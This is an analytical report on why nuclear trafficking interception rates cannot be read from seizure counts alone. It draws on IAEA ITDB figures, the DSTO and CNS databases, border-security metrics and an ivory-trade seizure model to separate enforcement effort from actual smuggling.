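# Estimating how many illicit transfers of weapons-related material are caught

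## What an interception rate is and why seizures alone do not reveal it

Illicit trafficking in weapons-related material is the theft or unauthorised sale or movement of things that could go into a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Police, customs officers and border guards stop some of it, and their governments announce many of the seizures, but they cannot announce the transfers they miss. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, considers the scale of nuclear trafficking hard to assess partly because thefts may go unnoticed and governments may not disclose the ones they notice.

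The interception rate is the share of attempted illicit transfers that authorities stop:

interception rate = transfers stopped ÷ (transfers stopped + transfers that got through)

An interception rate is the number of transfers seized divided by the sum of those seized and those that got through. Seizure records supply the number seized but not the number that got through. The same gap exists in the far larger cocaine trade. *Border Security Metrics* (2021), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the seizure rate for cocaine at ports of entry as a known quantity divided by an estimate of a flow that nobody can measure directly. For nuclear material, a fact sheet from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2019) gave the number of successful transactions as unknown. It was still unknown in the agency's March 2026 fact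 sheet, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

Suppose a country reports 12 seizures a year. It could be catching 80 percent of 15 attempted transfers and missing 3, or catching 10 percent of 120 and missing 108. The seizure count alone gives no reason to favour either possibility.

For some illicit goods, researchers can estimate the total supply without relying on seizures. *Global Rate of Interception of Illicit Opiates and Cocaine 1980-94* (Farrel, 1995) compared world seizures with estimates of world production. The UN's drugs office, UNODC, has charted a similar rate for opiates beside its figures for poppy cultivation, but warns that the result is "ultimately an abstract ratio". Stolen plutonium has no comparable production survey, and the closest substitute, the accounts of the states that made the plutonium, is too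 imprecise. *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* (Stanev and Fetter, 2017) cites the American accounts, which show that the United States made or acquired an estimated 111,700 kg of plutonium and can account for about 109,300 kg. There is no evidence that any of the remaining 2,400 kg was stolen, and most or all of it probably reflects errors in old estimates of production and waste. But the known plutonium seizures listed in the paper total only 0.37 kg, and a theft of that size would be too small to distinguish from the accounting error.

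### The materials

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is uranium that contains at least 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235. HEU and plutonium, which reactors produce from uranium fuel, are the weapon-usable materials, meaning that someone could make a nuclear explosive from them. In the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of each as the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out the possibility of a nuclear explosive. That amount is 8 kg for plutonium. For HEU it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, which is about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment or 125 kg at 20 percent.

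Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that these figures are benchmarks for deciding how often inspectors must visit a facility, although people often take them for the minimum that a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy starts from other assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium. A missing stock of less than 25 kg may therefore still be enough for a bomb.

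Most of the radioactive material that goes astray is more ordinary, such as the sources that hospitals and factories use for treatment, gauging and inspection. These sources cannot be made into a nuclear explosive, though the stronger ones can injure people and contaminate places. The IAEA sorts them into five categories by danger. Physics Today reports that of the 4,626 incidents in the agency's records from 1993 through 2025, 14 percent involved nuclear material of any kind, 60 percent involved other radioactive material, and the rest involved contaminated or other material. An interception rate for "radioactive material" would therefore mostly describe material that is useless for a nuclear bomb.

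Dual-use goods, such as certain pumps, machine tools and chemicals, have both lawful civilian uses and uses in weapons programmes. Much of what a chemical or biological programme needs is dual-use. It is hard to define what counts as an illicit attempt to acquire these goods, because the same purchase may be lawful or illicit depending on who finally uses them. Anyone who wants to count the attempts therefore has to know the end users first.

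### From attempt to published record

Suppose a worker at a nuclear plant steals some HEU and passes it to a middleman who hopes to sell it. (Insiders committed or assisted all but one of the known thefts of HEU and plutonium, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.) If the plant never notices the loss and the police never encounter the middleman, the transfer is missed at the first stage, and no later stage can pick it up unless someone confesses or the material turns up.

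An informer or an alarm at a border crossing may reveal a transfer, but officers stop it only if they then find the right car and hold it. The case file may sit in a provincial court under "theft", where nobody looking for nuclear cases would search. The government may also report the case abroad, most likely to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), which depends on voluntary reports. According to Nuclear Engineering International, only participating states and certain international bodies can consult the entries, while everyone else gets summaries.

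Cases are also reported late. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) lists 236 incidents reported in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, and attributes the rise to retrospective reporting. Such a rise largely reflects when officials filed their reports and is little evidence of a change in smuggling. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any incidents.

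So the published count may be lower than the true number of seizures, which means both the numerator and the denominator of the interception rate are uncertain. If police in the country with 12 published seizures actually stopped 20 of 120 attempted transfers, the interception rate is 17 percent. An outsider who knew the number of attempts would calculate 10 percent from the published count.

The dark figure is criminologists' term for the number of illicit transfers that happened but were never recorded. It is close to the number that got through, but not identical. A shipment that officers spotted, lost track of and recorded got through but is not part of the dark figure. A secret seizure is not part of it either, because somebody holds a file on it, even if that file is of little use to researchers.

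### Detection without interception

US border law distinguishes shipments or people that officers notice from those they stop. The U.S. Code's *Border security metrics* (2019) section defines a "got away" as someone whom officers directly or indirectly observe entering unlawfully, but who neither turns back nor ends up in custody. The Border Patrol calculates its own success rate by dividing arrests and turn-backs by the total of arrests, turn-backs and got-aways. The rate that Congress asked for also includes estimated undetected entries in that total.

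The difference can be large. With 800 arrests and turn-backs and 200 got-aways, the first rate is 80 percent. If another 500 people crossed without anyone noticing, the second is 53 percent. Official figures have differed by about as much. The San Diego broadcaster KPBS (2016) reported that an internal Department of Homeland Security report put the share of illegal entrants caught between border crossings in fiscal year 2015 at 54 percent, while the department had been citing 81 percent, based on a different counting method.

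At sea, separate organisations often handle detection and interception. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026) describes how a military task force detects drug boats and passes the information to law enforcement, often the Coast Guard, which must then reach and board them. Many vessels can escape even after they are detected. According to National Fisherman's *Inspector general says Coast Guard misses illegal fishing in US waters*, the department's inspector general found that the Coast Guard interdicted 21 percent of the foreign vessels detected fishing illegally in US waters, against a goal of 40 percent. The interception rate is that share multiplied by the chance of detection, so if patrols detected half of all such vessels, the authorities would be stopping about 10 percent.

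The 21 percent figure for fish does not carry over to HEU, because a government that knew HEU was being moved would presumably try harder to stop it. Multiplying the chance of detection by the chance of a response still applies, since even a perfect detector at a border post yields no interceptions if nobody responds to the alarm.

An interception rate also depends on whose interceptions are counted. When the Coast Guard spots a migrant boat and another agency stops it, the migrants count in the Coast Guard's denominator but not in its numerator. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 the Coast Guard interdicted about 37 percent of the known migrant flow by sea, but other US agencies or foreign partners stopped some of the other 63 percent. All authorities together therefore stopped more than 37 percent of the known flow. The share they stopped of the full flow, including boats nobody saw, is unknown.

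### Shipments, kilograms and networks

An interception rate can be calculated by shipment, which counts every attempt equally, or by weight, which gives larger loads more influence. The two can diverge quickly. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, when the Coast Guard moved ships from drug patrols to migrant patrols, its drug seizures fell by nearly half, from 218 to 112. The weight seized fell by only 23 percent, from 143 to 110 tonnes, because the average seizure grew from roughly 660 kg to 980 kg. GAO reports both series, and a reader who saw only one would get a different idea of how much the diversion had weakened drug interdiction.

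Nuclear seizures are even more lopsided, since most involve grams and a few involve kilograms. Suppose there are nine shipments of 10 grams and one of 5 kg. If police catch only the nine small ones, their interception rate is 90 percent by shipment but under 2 percent by weight. Stanev and Fetter list 21 well-documented seizures of weapon-usable material between 1992 and 2015, totalling 19.72 kg. In 1998, Russian security services reported that employees had tried to divert 18.5 kg of HEU from a facility in Chelyabinsk, but Stanev and Fetter exclude this case because it lacks definitive confirmation. Including it would add only one seizure to the numerator of a rate measured by shipment, but would nearly double the numerator of a rate measured by weight.

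The same 21 seizures could mean that very different amounts of material got through, depending on the unknown interception rate. If authorities caught 80 percent, by both shipment and weight, they missed about 5 shipments carrying some 5 kg. If they caught 10 percent, they missed 189 shipments carrying around 177 kg. If that 177 kg were HEU, it would contain at least one significant quantity at any enrichment, and about six at 90 percent. Both estimates of what got through assume that the missed shipments resembled the caught ones, which nobody can check.

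The interception rate by network is the share of smuggling networks that lose at least one shipment. It is usually much higher than the rate by shipment, because each shipment a network sends is another chance to be caught. If each shipment has a 10 percent chance of interception and the shipments are independent, a network that sends ten has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of losing none and a 65 percent chance of losing at least one.

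| Shipments sent | Chance of at least one interception | Average number that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 41% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 65% | 9 |
| 20 | 88% | 18 |

So a government can truthfully say that it catches most networks of this size while most of their goods still arrive. Which figure matters depends on what the buyer needs. A programme that needs all ten shipments and cannot replace a lost one fails 65 percent of the time, while one that can manage with eight usually succeeds.

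Assuming that the shipments are independent can overstate the chance of catching the network. If all ten rely on the same corrupt official, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance falls back towards 10 percent. On the other hand, investigating one seizure may lead police to the rest of the group and prevent later shipments. The 65 percent is only the chance of catching the network at least once, which may not be enough to close it down.

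### Who wants the number

The people who fund border controls want to know the interception rate so they can decide where to send ships, staff and scanners, a use that GAO calls essential. They often have to rely on other measures. The Coast Guard's main cocaine target, for example, used only the known flow as its denominator. The service missed that target in every fiscal year from 2015 to 2024, even though it lowered the target three times. Its officials argue that the measure does not capture their work, and the service has added measures of how well it uses the ships and aircraft it deploys. Those may well help it manage its fleet, but they cannot be used to work out how much cocaine gets through.

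Analysts of nuclear terrorism use the interception rate for a different purpose. Stanev and Fetter regard access to weapon-usable material as the largest barrier to a nuclear weapon, since even the best-equipped terrorist group could not produce it, and they want to know how much is already outside government control. The useful rate for this is by weight, because it converts kilograms seized into an estimate of kilograms still outside government control.

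The same barrier matters to anyone judging whether scarce material would stop a person who had AI help with the knowledge. They need to estimate how likely authorities are to stop one determined buyer, who might need a single large shipment or a whole series of small ones to arrive. An average across all smugglers may be a poor guide to this, because most smugglers in the known nuclear cases were amateurs.

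## What the nuclear trafficking databases record and leave out

Much of what outsiders know about nuclear trafficking comes from three databases. The ITDB contains only incidents that governments have reported or confirmed to the IAEA. The University of Salzburg's Database on Nuclear Smuggling, Theft and Orphan Radiation Sources (DSTO) adds cases from newspapers and other open sources. ("Orphan" sources are ones that nobody controls any more.) The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), an American research centre, collected both official and press reports for its Global Incidents and Trafficking Database. All three cover much more than smuggling, including loss-of-control incidents with no sign of criminal intent, such as a lost source or contaminated scrap metal.

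### Who fills the databases and who can read them

The IAEA set up its Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) in 1995, with records going back to 1993. Each participating state appoints a Point of Contact, who sends the agency a form about each incident. According to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* page, the agency encourages states to report illegal trade and movement whether or not it succeeded, so a government could also report a completed sale it learned about. Details travel only through these contacts, and the IAEA (2019) allows only a small number of its staff to open the complete database.

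A government can still publish its own entries. When a journalist asked the British Home Office for everything it had reported since 2015, the department sent a list of eight incidents (Pashby, 2026, *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015*). The murder of the former Russian intelligence officer Alexander Litvinenko with polonium-210 is one entry, and so is the temporary loss of fluorine-18, a medical isotope that loses half its radioactivity in under two hours.

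The fullest public description of the DSTO is *Nuclear Trafficking Issues in the Black Sea Region* (Zaitseva and Steinhäusler, 2014), written by the people who ran the database. It reports over 3,000 DSTO cases from 1991 to 2012, when the ITDB had 2,331. Part of the difference comes from the DSTO's earlier start, since it includes 77 cases from 1991 and 1992. Outsiders need the owners' permission to use the DSTO. Zaitseva was still maintaining it in 2014, but its present status is unclear.

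CNS launched its database in 2013 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and anyone could browse it. CNS's *Nuclear Trafficking 2020* (2020) gives a total of 1,205 incidents through 2019, and NTI's *Hundreds of Incidents of Lost Nuclear and Radioactive Material Logged* adds 352 for 2020 and 2021, for a total of 1,557. The count probably ends there, because a notice on NTI's *The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* page says that updates had stopped as of February 2023. An April 2026 notice on the *2019 Archive of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*, by Meyer, Lengacher and Oh, also describes the work as part of a past project.

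Its coverage was also narrow. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) along with the Center for Nonproliferation Studies*, the 2017 edition found more than 170 incidents in just 14 countries. The following year, 49 states reported incidents to the ITDB. Open sources capture more incidents where regulators publish reports and journalists read them, so the geographic distribution of press cases partly reflects how open each country is.

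That leaves the ITDB as the only one of the three that is clearly still growing, and outsiders cannot check its entries.

### What counts as an incident

The ITDB began as a record of illicit trafficking, which the IAEA defines as intentional unauthorised movement or trade, particularly with possible or proven criminal intent. The agency later widened it to every incident in which nuclear or other radioactive material is out of regulatory control. In 2016 it began sorting incidents into three groups:

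- Group I: a connection with trafficking or malicious use is confirmed or likely. This group also includes scams, in which the seller may have no radioactive material at all.
- Group II: the state's report contains too little information to judge.
- Group III: there is no such connection, or it is unlikely.

Nuclear Engineering International lists 4,626 incidents up to the end of 2025, of which 359 (8 percent) are in Group I, 1,120 (24 percent) in Group II and 3,147 (68 percent) in Group III. The table shows these totals beside the figures for 2023 to 2025. The 2023 and 2024 columns come from a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. The group figures for 2025 are the end-2025 totals minus the end-2024 totals, so they would be slightly wrong if the IAEA moved any older incidents between groups.

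| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 1993–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I (probably trafficking or malicious use) | 6 | 3 | 6 | 359 |
| Group II (intent unknown) | 10 | 22 | 55 | 1,120 |
| Group III (probably neither) | 152 | 122 | 175 | 3,147 |
| All incidents | 168 | 147 | 236 | 4,626 |

For 2024, the IAEA (2025) release has one fewer incident in Group II, one more in Group III, and the same three in Group I. The 147 incidents came from 32 of the 145 participating states.

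The IAEA counts the late reports behind the 2025 rise under the year they arrived. The database had 4,390 incidents at the end of 2024, and adding the 236 from 2025 gives exactly the new total of 4,626. If the IAEA had assigned late reports to the years when the incidents took place, the total would have grown by more than the 2025 figure. An unknown number of the 236 therefore concern earlier years, and the delay can be long. The Home Office listed Litvinenko's 2006 poisoning under 2016, when a public inquiry published its report.

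An incident's group depends on what the reporting state writes on its form. If a state gives very little detail, its incidents will go into Group II, which is three times the size of Group I. If every incident in Group II were trafficking, trafficking would make up 32 percent of the database instead of 8 percent. The uncertainty is greatest for thefts. According to the 2026 fact sheet, as quoted by Pashby, the intent behind 86.6 percent of thefts remains undetermined. Physics Today puts the share with a confirmed link to trafficking at nearly 4 percent.

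The definitions have also changed. Under its old scheme, the IAEA counted 419 incidents of unauthorised possession and related criminal activity from 1993 to 2012. By the end of 2018, after six more years of reports, Group I contained only 285. The count is probably lower because Group II now includes cases in which police found someone with radioactive material but never learned what the person meant to do with it. The IAEA warns readers not to compare figures from before and after the change. A reader who did so might wrongly conclude that smuggling had fallen by a third.

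Even entries that mention HEU or plutonium are often not smuggling cases. Through 2018 the ITDB had 33 incidents involving HEU, and 18 of them were in Group III. The IAEA expressed concern about HEU turning up repeatedly in metal recycling. It separately counts incidents involving plutonium smoke detectors and similar weak sources, and had recorded 60 of them across the three groups.

The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on what counts as an "incident", as Russian customs data show. In 2010, officials in two customs regions detected 7,311 attempts to move radioactive goods across the border, according to Zaitseva and Steinhäusler. Most involved scrap metal or naturally radioactive cargo, and the officials classed only 17 as offences. The DSTO's total for Russia from 1991 to 2012 is 298 incidents. An interception rate based on all 7,311 detections would look high, but it would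 mostly measure how well the detectors find harmless cargo.

### What governments leave out

In 2025, 111 of the 145 states participating in the ITDB reported nothing. Some of them probably had nothing to report. Others may have had border posts without working detectors, police who never told the Point of Contact about a case, or governments that preferred not to report. All of these count as zero in the totals. A single state can also distort the world figure by reporting more. The ITDB's count jumped in 2006 and 2007 because one state changed its reporting practice.

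Comparing the ITDB with open sources gives some idea of how much is missing. For 1993 to 1999, the DSTO lists 300 cases that states had not confirmed to the IAEA. States had confirmed only slightly more than half of the cases on the combined list. The true share could be higher, because some of the 300 may be press errors, or lower, because the list omits every case that neither a government nor a journalist reported. The comparison is also more than 25 years old, and Zaitseva and Steinhäusler describe the gap as a feature of the 1990s, with reporting improving later.

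The gap is wider by weight than by number of cases. Their paper lists 18 credible cases of illegal possession of HEU or plutonium between 1992 and 2011, totalling 19.6 kg. Russia had not confirmed four of them, which all involved kilograms of HEU and together account for 11.5 kg. One of the four took place in 1992, before the period that the ITDB covers. Of the other 17 cases, the ITDB has the 14 that states confirmed (82 percent), but these account for only 8.1 of 18.1 kg (45 percent).

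Russia confirmed two other kilogram-scale seizures, so a blanket policy of silence cannot explain the omissions. A government might withhold a case to protect an informer or an open investigation. It might also want to spare the ministry that lost the material from embarrassment in front of other governments, which can read the ITDB's entries despite its confidentiality rules. It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a case was left out because of secrecy, pride or bureaucratic neglect.

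Open sources miss cases too. In 1999 Victor Yerastov, who ran nuclear material accounting at Russia's atomic energy ministry, said the ministry's facilities had recorded 52 diversions of nuclear material between 1992 and 1995. The DSTO lists 21 thefts in Russia for those years, about 40 percent as many. The two numbers may cover slightly different events, since a "diversion" might include events that the DSTO would not call theft, and some of the 21 thefts may have happened outside the ministry's facilities. But Zaitseva and Steinhäusler think the true number of thefts was probably higher than 21, and Yerastov's 52 includes only the diversions that somebody noticed.

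The ITDB contains a possible check on unreported losses, because states report both missing radioactive sources and sources that turn up. If 100 orphan sources turned up and their owners had reported only 40 of them missing, that would suggest that most such losses go unreported, at least among sources that people eventually find. The IAEA's staff might be able to match the two sets of reports, but nobody can do so from the published totals.

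### Stolen material that is still missing

A theft that a state has reported is not part of the dark figure, but a later sale of the stolen material is if nobody recorded it. Reported thefts in which the material was never recovered therefore show where further transfers could have happened, but not whether they did.

States reported 730 thefts or attempted thefts between 1993 and 2025. Almost 55 percent took place during authorised transport, and the material is still missing in more than 59 percent of those cases. Nuclear Engineering International and one version of the Nuclear News article put the number of cases with missing material at "about 400". Another version of the Nuclear News article says only "in many cases". Environment Africa Magazine (2026) reported "over 400 incidents of stolen nuclear materials still unresolved".

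These numbers do not fit the percentages. Fifty-five percent of 730 is about 400, but that counts all thefts in transport, including those where the material was recovered. If the percentages are right, the material is still missing in 59 percent of those cases, or roughly 240. Unrecovered thefts from hospitals, building sites and other places would add to that total. The outlets use nearly identical wording, so the confusion probably started in the IAEA's press release.

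Some of the 240 may have ended in a recovery that the database doesn't show. According to the IAEA's 2019 fact sheet, most incidents involving Category 4 and 5 sources, the two least dangerous categories, have no follow-up report confirming recovery. A state may have found the source and never sent that report. The agency describes the recovery rate for Categories 1 to 3 as high and credits the authorities' search efforts, but it gives no percentage. JAEA's figures for 2024 are consistent with this, though they include only two stolen sources in Categories 2 and 3, too few to establish a rate. The authorities had recovered both, while ten of the 18 stolen sources in Categories 4 and 5 were still missing.

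If material is still missing in 59 percent of transport thefts, then at most 41 percent ended in a recovery or a failed attempt. That figure covers only thefts that an owner noticed and a government reported. It also includes many thieves who were not trying to supply anyone with radioactive material. According to the IAEA, devices that contain sources attract thieves because they appear to have resale or scrap value. The recovery rate for gauges stolen for scrap is very weak evidence of how often police would stop someone selling HEU to a weapon-maker.

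Most of the missing sources are not weapon material either. The industrial ones typically come from equipment for inspecting welds and other structures, or from construction and mining gauges, and commonly contain isotopes such as iridium-192 and caesium-137. No amount of either isotope can sustain the chain reaction a nuclear explosive needs. A few minutes near an unshielded Category 1 source can still kill someone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a DSTO count of 20 cases involving Category 1 sources and 90 involving Category 2, but fewer than 10 percent of the incidents in the DSTO involved material that posed a substantial security risk.

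For weapon-usable material, the more worrying gap may be thefts missing from the list of 730. The IAEA reports signs that the material in some seizures was a sample from a larger, unsecured stock. The ITDB would include the theft of such a stock only if its owner had noticed the loss and a government had chosen to report it.

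## Telling enforcement effort apart from smuggling in seizure trends

When a country reports more seizures than it did the year before, smuggling may have grown, police may have searched harder, or officials may have sent in more of their paperwork. Underwood (2023), in *Using seizure data to measure the scope and scale of organized crime*, describes the reported number as the result of all three, which amounts to a product:

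reported seizures = attempted shipments × interception rate × reporting rate

The interception rate here is the share of shipments that are intercepted, and the reporting rate is the share of seizures that reach the database. Underwood gives the example of three countries that each report 50 seizures. The last column follows from her figures.

| Country | Shipments | Interception rate | Seized | Reporting rate | Reported | Got through |
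|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 20% | 50 | 100% | 50 | 200 |
| B | 500 | 20% | 100 | 50% | 50 | 400 |
| C | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 10% | 50 | 500 |

Country C has the best police and the most smuggling, but it hides most of its seizures, so it looks the same as Country A.

A fall in seizures is just as ambiguous. Smugglers may have given up, or they may have switched to a route where nobody is looking. The one trained official who filed the reports may have left. The most recent year often looks low because staff haven't entered all its cases yet. Maps of smuggling routes have the same problem. If equal numbers of shipments go to two neighbouring countries and only one has competent police, the route to that country will look much busier.

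### The rise in nuclear incidents

The ITDB recorded about 50 incidents a year in the 1990s and about 150 a year after 2000. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler attribute the increase mainly to greater awareness, better reporting and new radiation detectors. The types of incident fit that explanation, since most of the growth came from loss-of-control incidents, while recorded cases of unauthorised possession and related crimes declined from a peak in 1994. The total is therefore a poor measure of the trend in trafficking.

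Most of the 2006 peak came from one state's new reporting practice. That state went back to its old practice in 2007, and the world total fell again. The DSTO has similar bumps. It lists 142 cases for 1999, compared with roughly 100 for 1993, but the increases of the late 1990s came mostly from radiation sources and loss-of-control incidents.

Radiation detectors can quickly inflate case counts because a lot of ordinary cargo is slightly radioactive. Only 17 of the 7,311 Russian customs detections in 2010 counted as offences. Customs officers in Kurgan, on the border with Kazakhstan, registered another 240 cases of goods with elevated radiation in the first five months of that year. Newspapers apparently don't cover most such cases because they are too trivial, so the DSTO understates how much detection at Russia's borders has grown. Including them all would add thousands of cases to its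 Russian total even if smuggling had not increased.

### The lull after 1994

Between 1992 and 1994, the authorities recovered stolen HEU or plutonium in at least seven cases that appeared to involve the former Soviet Union. Ewell (1998), in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995*, found no confirmed case in open sources for the next three years. ("NIS" stands for the newly independent states that succeeded the Soviet Union.)

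Ewell offers two possible reasons for a real decline in smuggling. The first is better security. An American programme to protect nuclear material in these states had agreements covering 9 sites in 1994, 19 in 1995 and 53 in 1998, and its annual budget rose from $11 million to $137 million. Some sites that had relied on a rusty padlock got vaults, video monitors and alarms. The second reason is that publicity about these efforts deterred would-be thieves.

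Ewell also gave four explanations in which smuggling continued unseen. Governments may have kept cases secret. Smugglers may have become more skilled. Thieves may have hidden material stolen before the security upgrades and waited for a better time to sell. Western intelligence services may have pursued fewer leads after a public outcry over a German sting in 1994. She thought it would be naive to conclude from the lull that the threat was over.

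Her best evidence for the pessimistic view comes from less dangerous material. Managers at a Russian isotope factory illegally exported iridium-192 for at least two years before customs officers noticed. In 1992, thieves stole a fuel assembly from a nuclear power plant in Lithuania, and authorities recovered pieces of it at least four times between December 1994 and June 1997. These cases show that a scheme can run for years without appearing in the records, and that one theft can lead to several seizures years later. They are weaker evidence that anyone was moving HEU in the same way.

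Part of the lull was a delay in reporting. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002), which drew on four more years of information, added a Moscow case from June 1995, in which security agents seized 1.7 kg of HEU. That moves the start of the gap to the middle of 1995. Potter and Sokova found no confirmed cases from then until 1998. The one possible exception is the disappearance of up to 2 kg of HEU from an institute in Sukhumi, in a breakaway region of Georgia, sometime between 1992 and 1997.

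Pessimists had argued that the amateurs whom police kept catching formed a "visible" market, which might be a poor guide to a more professional "invisible" one. A handful of cases from 1998 to 2001 persuaded Potter and Sokova that the pessimists "have a point", although they saw no clear evidence of a well-developed market. An invisible market is possible, but a lack of seizures is as consistent with it as a series of seizures. One of the newer cases also supports a less alarming explanation. An official at Russia's atomic energy ministry suggested that 3.7 kg of HEU seized in 2000 might have left its facility in the mid-1990s, and that the thief had been looking for a buyer for years.

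Zaitseva (2002), in *Illicit Trafficking in the Southern Tier and Turkey since 1999*, argues that some of the traffic had moved from Europe to the Caucasus, Central Asia and Turkey. Her yearly figures, which include press reports of varying reliability, give these totals for incidents involving nuclear material:

| | 1992–1994 | 1999–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 99 | 26 |
| Caucasus, Central Asia and Turkey | 4 | 20 |

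Europe's total fell by 73 and the southern total rose by 16. Most of the smuggling may have stopped and a little of it moved south. Or all of it may have moved, and a case in the south was only 22 percent as likely to enter the records as a case in Europe. Zaitseva describes the south's border controls as notoriously lax and its officials as often corrupt, so a difference of that size is easy to believe.

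There is also a bias in the other direction. The United States had recently supplied radiation detectors to many southern border posts, and Zaitseva acknowledges that some of the rise may come from "looking harder". The detectors probably explain more of the increase in seizures of radioactive sources than of uranium and plutonium. Of the 15 seizures of enriched uranium or plutonium that she lists for the region, two came from border checks and eleven from intelligence operations, although the intelligence services may also have increased their efforts.

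Zaitseva and Steinhäusler reported in 2014 that there had been 29 uranium thefts from Russian nuclear facilities in the 1990s and four since then. They conclude that theft has become less likely but that some of the material stolen earlier may still be for sale. This is probably the best explanation of the lull, though seizure counts alone could not have established it. The strongest support is the spending on locks, vaults and alarms, which is on record whether or not police seize anything.

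### How the ivory model works

To separate effort from smuggling, an analyst needs some measure of effort besides the number of seizures. The best-developed attempt uses the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS), a database of ivory seizures set up under CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species. Underwood, Burn and Milliken (2013), in *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade*, fitted a statistical model to 11,857 seizures from 68 countries between 1996 and 2011. For country *i*, type of ivory *k* and year *t*, the expected number of reported seizures is:

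μᵢₖₜ = λᵢₖₜ × φᵢₜ × θᵢₜ

Here λ is the number of illegal transactions, φ the interception rate and θ the reporting rate. The model divides ivory into six types, raw and worked (carved) in three weight classes each. The two rates have no *k* because the model assumes that a country is equally good at catching all six types. This is a strong assumption, since a country may be much better at finding a container of tusks than a carving in a tourist's luggage.

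Nobody can observe φ or θ, so the model estimates them from indicators:

log(φ ÷ (1 − φ)) = weighted sum of enforcement indicators

log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) = weighted sum of reporting indicators

Using the logarithm of the odds keeps each rate between 0 and 100 percent. An interception rate of 20 percent, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. If a better score on some indicator doubles the odds, they become 1 to 2 and the rate rises to 33 percent.

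The third quantity, λ, follows a smooth curve over time, with a different starting level and slope for each country. Actual counts vary around μ more than a Poisson distribution allows, so the model uses a negative binomial distribution. It estimates the curves and the weights together, with a range of plausible values for each.

Underwood and colleagues tried 14 indicators, including measures of corruption, income and inequality, and kept four.

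| Indicator | Calculation | Rate it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement ratio | Seizures the country made ÷ all seizures it was involved in, for the previous year | Interception |
| Rule of law | A World Bank governance score | Interception |
| Data collection score | Share of the country's records that ETIS requested, collected on a visit or received from an automated system | Reporting |
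| CITES reporting score | Annual reports submitted ÷ years as a party to the treaty | Reporting |

The law enforcement ratio takes into account a country's known failures as well as its seizures. If officers in Malaysia seize ivory being shipped from Tanzania to China, the case counts against Tanzania, which had a chance to stop the shipment, but not against China, which the ivory never reached. A country that made 8 seizures and let through 32 shipments that other countries later caught would have a ratio of 8 out of 40, or 0.2.

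Correcting for differences in interception and reporting can reverse a comparison between countries. Cameroon reported far fewer small seizures of raw ivory than the United States, but it also had very low interception and reporting rates. After adjusting for these, Underwood and colleagues estimate that the two countries had similar numbers of transactions from 1996 to 1998 and that Cameroon had increasingly more after that. Worldwide, they found that the number of transactions roughly tripled from 1998 to 2011, with most of the growth after 2007. Of the four indicators, the data collection score had the greatest effect, which suggests that differences in reporting distorted the raw ivory figures at least as much as differences in policing.

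All these estimates are relative. If λ doubles and φ halves, μ stays the same, so the two situations can't be distinguished from the data. In Underwood's three-country example, the method could at best show that the numbers of shipments from A, B and C are in the ratio 100 to 200 to 400. It would give the same answer if they had 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 shipments and interception rates of 2, 2 and 5 percent. So even a perfect version of this model could show whether a country's interception rate was rising or falling, but not whether it was 20 percent or 2 percent.

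The indicators can also miss changes in enforcement, so if customs officers get better scanners and none of the four scores change, the model will attribute the extra seizures to extra smuggling. The law enforcement ratio can also be misleading for destination countries. Ivory that reaches its final destination has no later border to cross, so a destination country scores close to 1 even if its policing is weak. Later versions add a "trade chain index" to correct for this, based on how often a country appears in the records as a destination and how often at other points. Seizures represent what Underwood calls the "failed" part of the trade, and no indicator can make up for the lack of data on groups that never lose a shipment.

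The Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS) ran for more than twenty years before it had a full outside evaluation. *Review of the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS)* (Ponziani and Di Filippo, 2021) examined, among other things, whether the system's analyses were scientifically robust. It includes an annex of documents that raise major concerns about the method.

CITES's *Report on the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS)* (2022) gives the fullest recent analysis, using 16,818 records from 2008 to 2020. It finds that the trade peaked in 2014–2015 and had returned to about its 2008 level by 2020, which agrees with the trend from a separate programme that monitors the killing of elephants. But the pandemic makes 2020 very hard to interpret. Travel restrictions may have reduced smuggling, while illness and new duties may have left fewer officers to look for it. The law enforcement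 ratio cannot help much here because the model uses the previous year's value, which does not reflect officers falling ill in 2020. When the analysts left 2020 out, total transactions rose from 2018 to 2019.

TRAFFIC, which manages ETIS, summarised a newer analysis in its briefing for the 2025 CITES conference. It reported that small and medium shipments of raw ivory continued to decline from 2021 to 2023, while large raw shipments and worked ivory had stabilised. It also cautioned against drawing conclusions from the published seizure totals alone, because they are not adjusted for bias.

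### Applying the model to nuclear cases

Some of the indicators would be easy to find for nuclear trafficking. The World Bank's governance scores, for example, apply regardless of what is being smuggled. The IAEA's staff could probably build a reporting score from their own files, based on how regularly each state reports, how late its reports are, and whether it had to be asked for them.

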